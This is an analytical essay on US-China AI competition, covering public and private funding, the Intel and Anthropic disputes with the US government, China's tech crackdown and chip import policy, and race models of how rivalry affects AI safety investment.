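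Bank of America forecast in 2025 that capital spending on AI in China would reach as much as 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year, with about $56 billion from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies. If the forecast was roughly right, public money paid for more than half. Alibaba has promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, or a twelfth of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026.

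The Chinese state also finances the chip industry. The third phase of its main chip investment fund began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) and the finance ministry as its largest shareholder. In early 2025 state investors set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies.

Much of the public money in China has gone to local projects without a clear strategic purpose. After ChatGPT became popular, local governments encouraged the building of hundreds of data centres, partly because officials needed a new source of growth while the property market was failing. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused. Some data centres were in the wrong places or had chips that suited few customers.

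### Why the source of the money does not reveal the motive

A government may build a port to shelter its navy or to help farmers export fruit. A private shipping company may build one because it expects the navy to rent it. An observer therefore cannot infer a port's purpose from who owns it.

In AI, too, the source of the money does not show whether the motive is security or commerce. The idle Chinese data centres are publicly funded, but local officials' wish for higher growth figures explains them better than fear of the United States does. An American company may invest its own money because its founders think a hostile government would otherwise get dangerous technology first. The US government may also be glad to let shareholders pay. It would have reason to let the four companies spend $730 billion whether it feared China or only wanted a prosperous technology industry.

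The source of the money shows who could stop the work by ceasing to pay. If American investors lost faith in AI, Washington would struggle to replace their money. Beijing could more easily keep Chinese chipmakers going through years of losses. Private spending on this scale therefore suggests that the American side of the rivalry would be much smaller if companies had no stake in it, whatever their motives. This spending is weak evidence of whether the US government sets its own aims. The clashes between the government and companies are more useful for judging that.

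### The government's stake in Intel

On 7 August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan was still chief executive on 22 August, when Intel announced that the US government would become one of its largest shareholders.

Under the agreement, the government was to receive 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. The total of about $8.9 billion came from money the government had already awarded to Intel, with $5.7 billion from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The market price that day was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $1.9 billion more than the government paid. The government received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

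The United States had a security reason to help Intel, the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors. If China attacked Taiwan, the United States would need factories elsewhere. But a subsidy is also consistent with a commercial explanation, and taking shares in exchange does not make a factory safer.

Two details of the government's agreement with Intel suggest different motives. The government may buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. That business lost $13.4 billion in 2024, and some investors wanted Intel to separate from it. The clause makes a separation more expensive, which makes sense for a government that wants an American company to keep making chips. However, the government released Intel from many of the construction milestones attached to the original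 grants. Officials who cared most about factories would have had good reason to keep those conditions, but the government gave them up for shares, which can make it money without producing any chips.

The deal also suggests the limits of the government's power. Trump could endanger the job of Intel's chief executive and get a tenth of the company on favourable terms, but he could not make other companies order chips from Intel's factories, which have no future as a business without orders.

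### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over who decides how the armed forces may use an AI model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, sets out the main facts, which neither party contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for work that its ordinary customers may not do, including offensive cyber operations. It kept two contractual restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

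In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

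On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

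The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Read literally, it could have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with compute. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government wrote its whole justification, a four-page memorandum, after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after they blacklisted it. Lin thought all of this was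 inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, as was the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed about the government's powers under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design future versions to refuse military tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon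 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her opinion that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but the California ruling had struck down the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.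 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute says about motives

The Pentagon's victory in the appeals court is weak evidence that security motivated its blacklisting of Anthropic, because the majority considered whether the Pentagon had grounds to call the company a risk, not why officials did so. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

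The Pentagon's original demand is easier to explain by security. An army has good reason to want a supplier that cannot object during a war, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no company would have a veto over his department. But he could have met that need by changing suppliers, since he said he had many others to choose from and Amodei had offered to help with the change. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor went well beyond that need. According to Segal, the Pentagon imposed the label while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran, and apparently meant to punish the company and intimidate others.

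Commercial explanations account for the ban on Anthropic no better than security explanations do. On the world-system account, the United States should be trying to keep a profitable industry, but hurting one of its three or four leading developers does not help it do that. Competitors might pick up Anthropic's government work, but there is little sign that the industry as a whole wanted the ban. Four trade associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in a personal capacity.

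Anthropic's conduct is also hard to explain by profit, at least in the short run, because it risked far more revenue than it could have earned by keeping the two restrictions. A reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, but its managers could hardly have expected this to make up for losing every defence contractor as a customer.

As in Krasner's cases, the US government found it easier to refuse a company than to make it act. It could stop buying Claude and frighten other buyers, but it did not get Claude without the two restrictions. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not. Competition between developers gave the government more leverage, because a company that refuses is easier to punish when others will take its place.

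### Ant Group and the campaign against technology companies

Chinese officials have overruled their companies more forcefully. Ant Group, the financial technology company linked to Alibaba, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. The share sale would have been the largest in history. In a speech on 24 October, its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and complained that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day.

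There was a legitimate financial reason to intervene. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses, but kept only about 2 per cent, or 43 billion yuan, on its own books. Banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk. Draft rules that regulators published on 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. If that requirement had applied to all of Ant's lending, Ant would have had to fund about 645 billion yuan itself. Investors who bought Ant's shares at the planned price would have paid for a business that was about to change substantially.

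The timing suggests that the speech mattered too, because regulators had known about Ant's lending model for years and had let the sale go ahead until the last two days.

A campaign against the whole technology industry followed. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July they began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had raised $4.4 billion in New York, and banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Alibaba's share price fell by more than three quarters in two years, though a weaker economy also contributed. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

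State autonomy explains the campaign better than corporate influence does, since the losers included the most valuable private companies in China. Fear of the United States explains only part of it. Officials worried that Didi's data could reach American authorities, but tutoring companies posed no such danger. The campaign better fits Pearson and colleagues' argument that Chinese leaders tightened their control over business because they feared for their regime's survival. A proponent of the Marxist view of relative autonomy could reply that the state sacrificed consumer internet companies to direct money into chips and other industries with better long-run prospects. Some Chinese officials did want to redirect money this way, but that does not explain why they acted so suddenly against Ant.

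The campaign also had limits. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation swings between lax and harsh, because regulators hold back while the leadership wants growth and overreact once the leadership signals displeasure. By 2023 the economy was weak and officials were again praising the companies they had punished. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek.

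Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands Chinese technology companies, and counts the stability of that relationship among China's advantages in AI. These events fit the claim about command better than the claim about stability. Beijing could stop almost anything its companies planned, but it then needed them to invest and hire again, and officials cannot make investors confident by decree.

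### Beijing's refusal of the H200

When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese developers wanted to buy it, but their government held back purchases. This is the most useful Chinese case for comparing the security and commercial explanations because it directly concerns frontier AI.

James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first Chinese import licences for H200 chips in August 2026. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in November several large internet companies had each brought in about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong.

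These restrictions helped raise the price of chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200 chips sold for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market. One person familiar with the matter said this was about three times the price a year earlier, which amounts to an increase of roughly $75,000 per chip. American controls caused part of the shortage, but Beijing could have relieved much of it by letting the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland.

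Under the state-centric account, Chinese officials would act this way if they wanted to escape dependence. Washington had already reversed its decisions on Nvidia's chips more than once, so those officials had good reason to doubt that supplies would last. In 2025 Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chip allowed hidden access, and Nvidia denied that it did.

The world-system account can also explain the refusal. A semi-peripheral state that wants to enter a monopolised industry has to give its own companies customers while their products are still inferior. Huawei gains from every H200 that stays in Hong Kong, and China's internet companies lose.

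Beijing's policy on imported chips helps to separate the two motives. CNA cites a report in The Information that officials were willing to approve limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running models after training). Chinese chips are further behind in training, so the policy gives developers some American chips where they need them most and reserves the inference market for Chinese chipmakers. Concern about dependence doesn't fully explain this policy, because a government with only that concern would have considered it more dangerous to rely on a rival for training than for inference. Nor does concern about the quality of China's best models, since Beijing would then have let in many more chips.

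Fear of falling behind in computing power also makes it hard to explain why companies must keep most of their allowance abroad, because Washington can cut off a chip in a foreign data centre more easily than one in Shanghai. But a chip kept abroad does not compete with Huawei for orders inside China, and it cannot give an American company hidden access to a Chinese data centre. The decision fits a mixture of industrial protection and distrust of American hardware.

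Chinese companies could not make Beijing accept the chips they wanted most, so they kept looking for other ways round the shortage. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's published plans focus mainly on spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its "AI+" initiative to promote AI in scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no comparable target for building superintelligence or even overtaking the best American model.

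In October 2025 the Communist Party adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. This is close to Ding's view that countries become powerful by using a technology widely. The recommendations use more urgent language about chips, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies for which China depends on other countries.

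Governments do not publish their most secret projects, so how they use their chips is better evidence than what they announce. A state in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably gather its best chips in one place. China's computing power is spread among internet companies, telecom operators and local governments. The 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong had about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Beijing could have admitted them all and assigned them to DeepSeek, but it followed the same pattern and let several companies have about 10,000 each.

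This makes it unlikely that Beijing was treating superintelligence as an emergency in 2026. But Beijing also wants AI for military use. The Party's recommendations call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces as well. In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models to drive itself. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the contracts went to fairly young companies from outside the traditional defence industry.

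An army does not need the largest AI models to improve its drones, logistics and analysis of satellite images. It can use models a year or two behind, and it also benefits when its country has many capable AI companies. One policy can therefore promote AI adoption in both the economy and the armed forces, and official documents will not show which of the two matters more to Xi.

Beijing has made its clearest sacrifices in pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. Chinese leaders could want self-sufficiency to protect the country from American pressure or to gain a share of a very profitable industry. These aims will lead to different policies only once Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's. If Beijing then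 let its companies buy whichever chips they liked, that would suggest industrial protection had been the main aim. If it still kept American chips out of important systems while Chinese chipmakers were winning customers abroad, fear of American pressure would be the better explanation.

### Whether one account fits both countries

No single account fits both countries well. In China, officials have the last word, as the state-centric account holds. They overruled both Ant and the developers who wanted H200s. That account explains the officials' aims less fully, because protecting Huawei's market and trying to move into high-profit production look much like what Wallerstein would expect. The lobbying account explains little in either Chinese case.

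In the United States, the alliance account describes normal times better. Companies pay for the technology and decide what to build, while the government offers them protection abroad and asks for help in return. Officials in Washington depend on companies in a way that officials in Beijing do not, because they don't have the $730 billion a year it would take to replace them. But the government can seriously damage companies that openly defy it, and the alliance account would not have predicted its treatment of Anthropic.

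In the clashes with Ant and Anthropic, the head of a leading company criticised the government's position in public, and officials responded with measures out of proportion to the original problem. Neither security nor profit explains this pattern. Political leaders in both countries seem to want companies to respect their authority, and they will give up some of their country's technological strength to secure that respect.

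The companies had very different means of resisting. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months and eventually gave up control of Ant. Amodei sued, winning in one court and losing in another. In September 2026, he and Sam Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI.

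## How rivalry between states and between firms should affect safety investment

Amodei and Altman warned the Security Council about dangers that their own companies could reduce by investing in safety. Safety investment is the money, staff and compute that a developer or government commits, and the delay it accepts, to prevent harm from AI. The security and commercial explanations of the rivalry lead to different expectations about which harms developers and governments will invest in preventing and which competitors will tempt a developer to skimp on safety.

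### What each account predicts

If states compete for security, a government should pay for precautions that protect its secrets and its control over its own weapons, and resist those that slow it down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races for dangerous technologies, gives a nuclear example of each. Permissive action links keep control in leaders' hands by stopping anyone from launching or detonating a warhead without a secret code. But President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond quickly, even though he knew this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

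A government might still accept a limit on its own AI if its rival accepted the same limit and both feared the same disaster. Both might fear, for example, that terrorists will steal a model that can help make weapons, or that an AI warning system will misidentify a military exercise as an attack.

China's rules for chatbots fit part of this prediction. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the final rules of July 2023 dropped a licensing requirement from the draft, but kept security assessments and the demand that chatbots respect "core socialist values". Beijing removed a likely source of delay and kept control. However, a one-party state would want to control what chatbots say even if it had no foreign rival.

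On the world-system account, companies would spend on safety mainly to protect their revenue. A company would pay to stop its model from leaking customers' files, because those customers would otherwise leave. It would spend less to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. Large companies might also welcome expensive safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford. They would oppose most other rules, citing the rivalry with China even against rules that have no effect on military power.

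| Safety measure | If security comes first | If profit comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a model against foreign spies | The government pays for it or requires it | Companies pay as far as a theft would cost them sales |
| Making a chatbot's medical advice reliable | The government takes little interest | Companies pay, because customers care |
| Testing whether a model helps terrorists | The government pays, and may share results with its rival | Companies do what the law or their reputation requires |
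| Delaying a more powerful model | The government agrees if the foreign rival delays too | Companies agree if their main competitors delay too, wherever they are |

Many measures would protect both the state and a company's revenue, so they do little to distinguish the security explanation from the commercial one. Decisions about delay are more informative, because the explanations differ on whether a developer that refuses to wait is responding to a competitor in China or to one in its own country.

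### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this problem with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

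A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how bad it thinks the rival's success would be. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then almost s − Δ, since it values success at 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore undercuts the leader when

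s − Δ > s(1 − e)

This is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether or not it undercuts the leader's safety level, so it has no reason to do so. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although neither team's capability has changed.

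Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The best team's average lead over the second is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

In the model, safety work always slows a developer down, which is too pessimistic for some of that work. An AI system that follows instructions reliably, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. The formula applies only to precautions that put a developer behind, such as months of testing before a release.

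### Domestic and foreign competitors

The enmity in the formula is the follower's, so how safely a leading American company can proceed depends on how much its followers dislike the prospect of its success. The security and commercial accounts disagree about which followers dislike it most. If states compete for security, the Chinese government should fear American success far more than a second American company does, because that company's owners live under the same government and army as the leader's. If profit drives the race, the second American company may have more to lose, because it sells to the same customers as the leader.

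Suppose an American leader is 0.2 ahead of a Chinese developer and 0.05 ahead of another American one, and both followers have an enmity of 0.4. The American follower limits safety, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. A chip ban that doubles the lead over China to 0.4 does not change that level, because export controls raise safety only if the foreign rival is the one limiting it.

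If all teams have equal enmity, the nearest rival always limits the leader's safety level. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but do not work out that case. By the same reasoning, the leader has to avoid tempting any follower, so the lowest ratio of its lead to a follower's enmity (Δ/e) sets the limit. If the American follower's enmity is only 0.1 and the Chinese developer's is 1, the American one would tolerate a safety level of up to 0.5 and the Chinese one only 0.2. Doubling the lead over China then raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

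A ban can also make China more hostile. If it widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the level of safety China would tolerate falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Washington can also deal with a race between American companies by requiring the same precautions of all of them. In the first example, a rule that held both American companies to a safety level of 0.5 would stop them from undercutting each other, and the Chinese developer would still have no reason to try. In this model, a lead over China lets American companies take more precautions, but companies competing with each other will not do so unless something restrains them. Anyone who supports export controls for the sake of safety should therefore support domestic regulation too. Those who support the controls but oppose every domestic rule probably want the lead for another purpose, or doubt that the rules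 would prevent much harm.

Governments could also try to reduce enmity between companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to firms and considers an agreement in which they promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. This would make winning less attractive compared with losing.

### Why a lag in months is not Δ

The available measurements suggest that American developers' closest competitors are usually American. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

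Leads among the American models are much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead was about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be a company replacing its own model, so the figures may exaggerate how quickly competitors catch up, but the median is still far below seven months.

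If Chinese and American followers had the same enmity, these figures would mean that the race among American companies limits safety, and that a longer lead over China would add little. But the figures are lags in months, while Δ in the model is the amount of safety a follower would have to give up to catch up. Calculating Δ from a lag would require knowing how many months a developer saves by skipping precautions.

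Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a follower 14 months. A seven-month lag then gives a Δ of 0.5, and a seven-week lag gives a Δ of about 0.12. With an enmity of 0.4, a leader whose only rival is the Chinese developer, seven months behind, could take every precaution. A leader with an American competitor seven weeks behind would choose a safety level of about 0.29. If dropping every precaution saved only six weeks, the leader could take every precaution in both cases.

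Measuring the gap in index points does not solve the problem. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about 8 points. But Epoch AI also finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and only four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the difficulty arises partly because companies release models at irregular intervals. An analyst who compares a Chinese model with the last American model below its score gets a longer lag than one who compares it with the next American model above.

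Percentages can be even more misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7 per cent, but a small difference in scores can take months of work to close.

### Uncertainty, secrecy and frustrated followers

In the race model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

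exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 2 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e), so the simpler formula describes the most decisive race.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more. States therefore have less reason to take risks if Ding is right that AI brings power slowly than if Hendrycks and colleagues are right.

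Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should reveal their capabilities to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In the example with two teams and an average risk of 80 per cent, ignorance would reduce the risk to 70 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that under openness, states that discover a large gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to win. In one of their examples, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. The greater openness that Hendrycks and colleagues want, to keep deterrence by sabotage stable, could therefore make a race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high.

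The historical evidence for this is mixed. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which secrecy made a state believe it was far behind and take risks. But a state can build many missiles without building them carelessly, so the example provides little evidence about precautions. Their account of the atomic bomb is more relevant. As late as 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Once success looked likely, the United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite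 the atmosphere.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, which seems realistic for AI. Each state then has less influence over the total risk, so it takes less care. When states know nothing about capabilities and both sides matter equally, safety falls by a fifth at an enmity of 0.4 and by half at an enmity of 1.

A longer lead may not help if the follower becomes desperate. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn more about a technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have a real chance, waits. A hostile and fairly capable follower deploys early because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The shared risk falls if this follower catches up. Chip controls could therefore be most dangerous when they hold China back but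 leave it a real chance of winning. A seven-month lag is not enough to tell whether China is in that position.

Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent per attempt. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle on waiting while one is behind and using a weaker, safer version if it catches up. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each attempt safer but increase the overall danger of the race. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it is less likely when enmity is high, since very hostile states may already be taking the risk.

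One experiment lends a little support to the worry about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. Players also tended to choose it when it gave them a chance to catch up, while their general attitude to risk predicted little. A simplified game is weak evidence of how a cabinet or company board would act, but the result suggests that visible caution by one side could affect the other.

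Companies that race for profit may also become careless in a way that fear of a foreign army does not explain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers an industry in which the danger remains after everyone stops advancing. Firms stop when the proportional gain in profit from another step is no greater than

λ′ / (r + λ)

Here λ is the yearly risk of collapse, λ′ is how much another step adds to it, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. Suppose that r and λ are both 5 per cent and λ′ is 2 percentage points. Firms stop once a step would raise profits by 20 per cent or less. If λ is 15 per cent instead, they continue until the gain falls to 10 per cent, because they have less expected future profit to lose. A warning that AI is already very dangerous could therefore fail to slow them. Evidence that the next model would add a lot to the danger should work better.

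### When rivals should agree on limits

The race model shows why two states might want an agreement. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.5 and the follower 0.3. If they agree that the leader will win and take every precaution, both payoffs double, to 1 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower.

With an enmity of 1, however, the follower gets nothing with or without the agreement. Even if both sides fear the same disaster, the follower gains from the agreement only if it thinks the disaster is worse than its rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for conditions under which self-interest would lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It allows for this difference by counting the harm from an uncontrolled system separately from the harm of submitting to a rival. It also reduces a government's choice to pausing completely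 or racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

Cheating is the other obstacle. Once the leader has promised complete safety, the follower can choose a safety level just below 0.8 and win, which is worth almost 0.8 to it instead of 0.6. The two states have no common government to punish this, so they need inspections or some continuing reason to comply. Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest one such reason in *The IAEA Solution*. The follower gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and the leader can stop sharing them if the follower cheats. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is in a middle range.

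Two American companies face the same temptation to spend less on safety, but Washington can enforce a limit on both. On the state-centric account, we would expect it to do so when the limit protects the country without slowing it much relative to China. On the world-system account, we would expect Washington to hesitate whenever the limit would move profits abroad, even to an ally's company that posed no military threat.

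### The case against trading regulation for speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments misunderstand the race. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured its lead. He argues that this belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation significantly slows developers, and being first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

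Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing how fast Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. He attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

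These figures probably overstate how far China has caught up. Two good models will both score near the top of an old test even if they differ widely on harder work, and Epoch AI still finds a lag of months. A larger problem is that racing can still be rational when leads are short. In the race model, a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners when its competitor is close behind. Abiri's conclusion follows only if being briefly ahead is worth little, and he concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

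Abiri's doubts about whether regulation slows developers matter more for the race model. If skipping precautions saves little time, even a short lead is a large Δ, and a developer can be careful without giving up its lead. Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed up development, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards. If leads in AI really last about seven weeks, a developer could lose its place at the frontier during a two-month test before release, although that objection doesn't apply if its competitors have to run the same test.

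Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. He also accepts that officials' security concerns are central to it. One way to find out whether security concerns or companies' interests matter more would be to show officials good evidence that a particular safety test takes almost no time. If they worry mainly about China, they are likely to require the test even if companies object. If they refuse and still cite China as the reason, companies' interests become the more likely explanation.

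## What developers and governments have done about safety under competition

Under the race model, a developer takes fewer precautions when its closest competitor is near. Testing this directly would require comparing each developer's safety spending with the size of its lead, but developers publish too little for that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he gives no figure for staff, money or compute. Even if he did, it would be hard to compare with another company's figure, because developers have no common definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety at one company and as product development at another.

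OpenAI made the best-known numerical promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its promised share. A specific figure is easier to check than "a substantial fraction", but only for people inside the company.

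The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety practices, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. These grades fit a race in which followers take more risks than leaders. Meta did no better than DeepSeek, so being American does not make a developer careful. But the index relies heavily on what companies disclose, which favours those that publish long safety documents.

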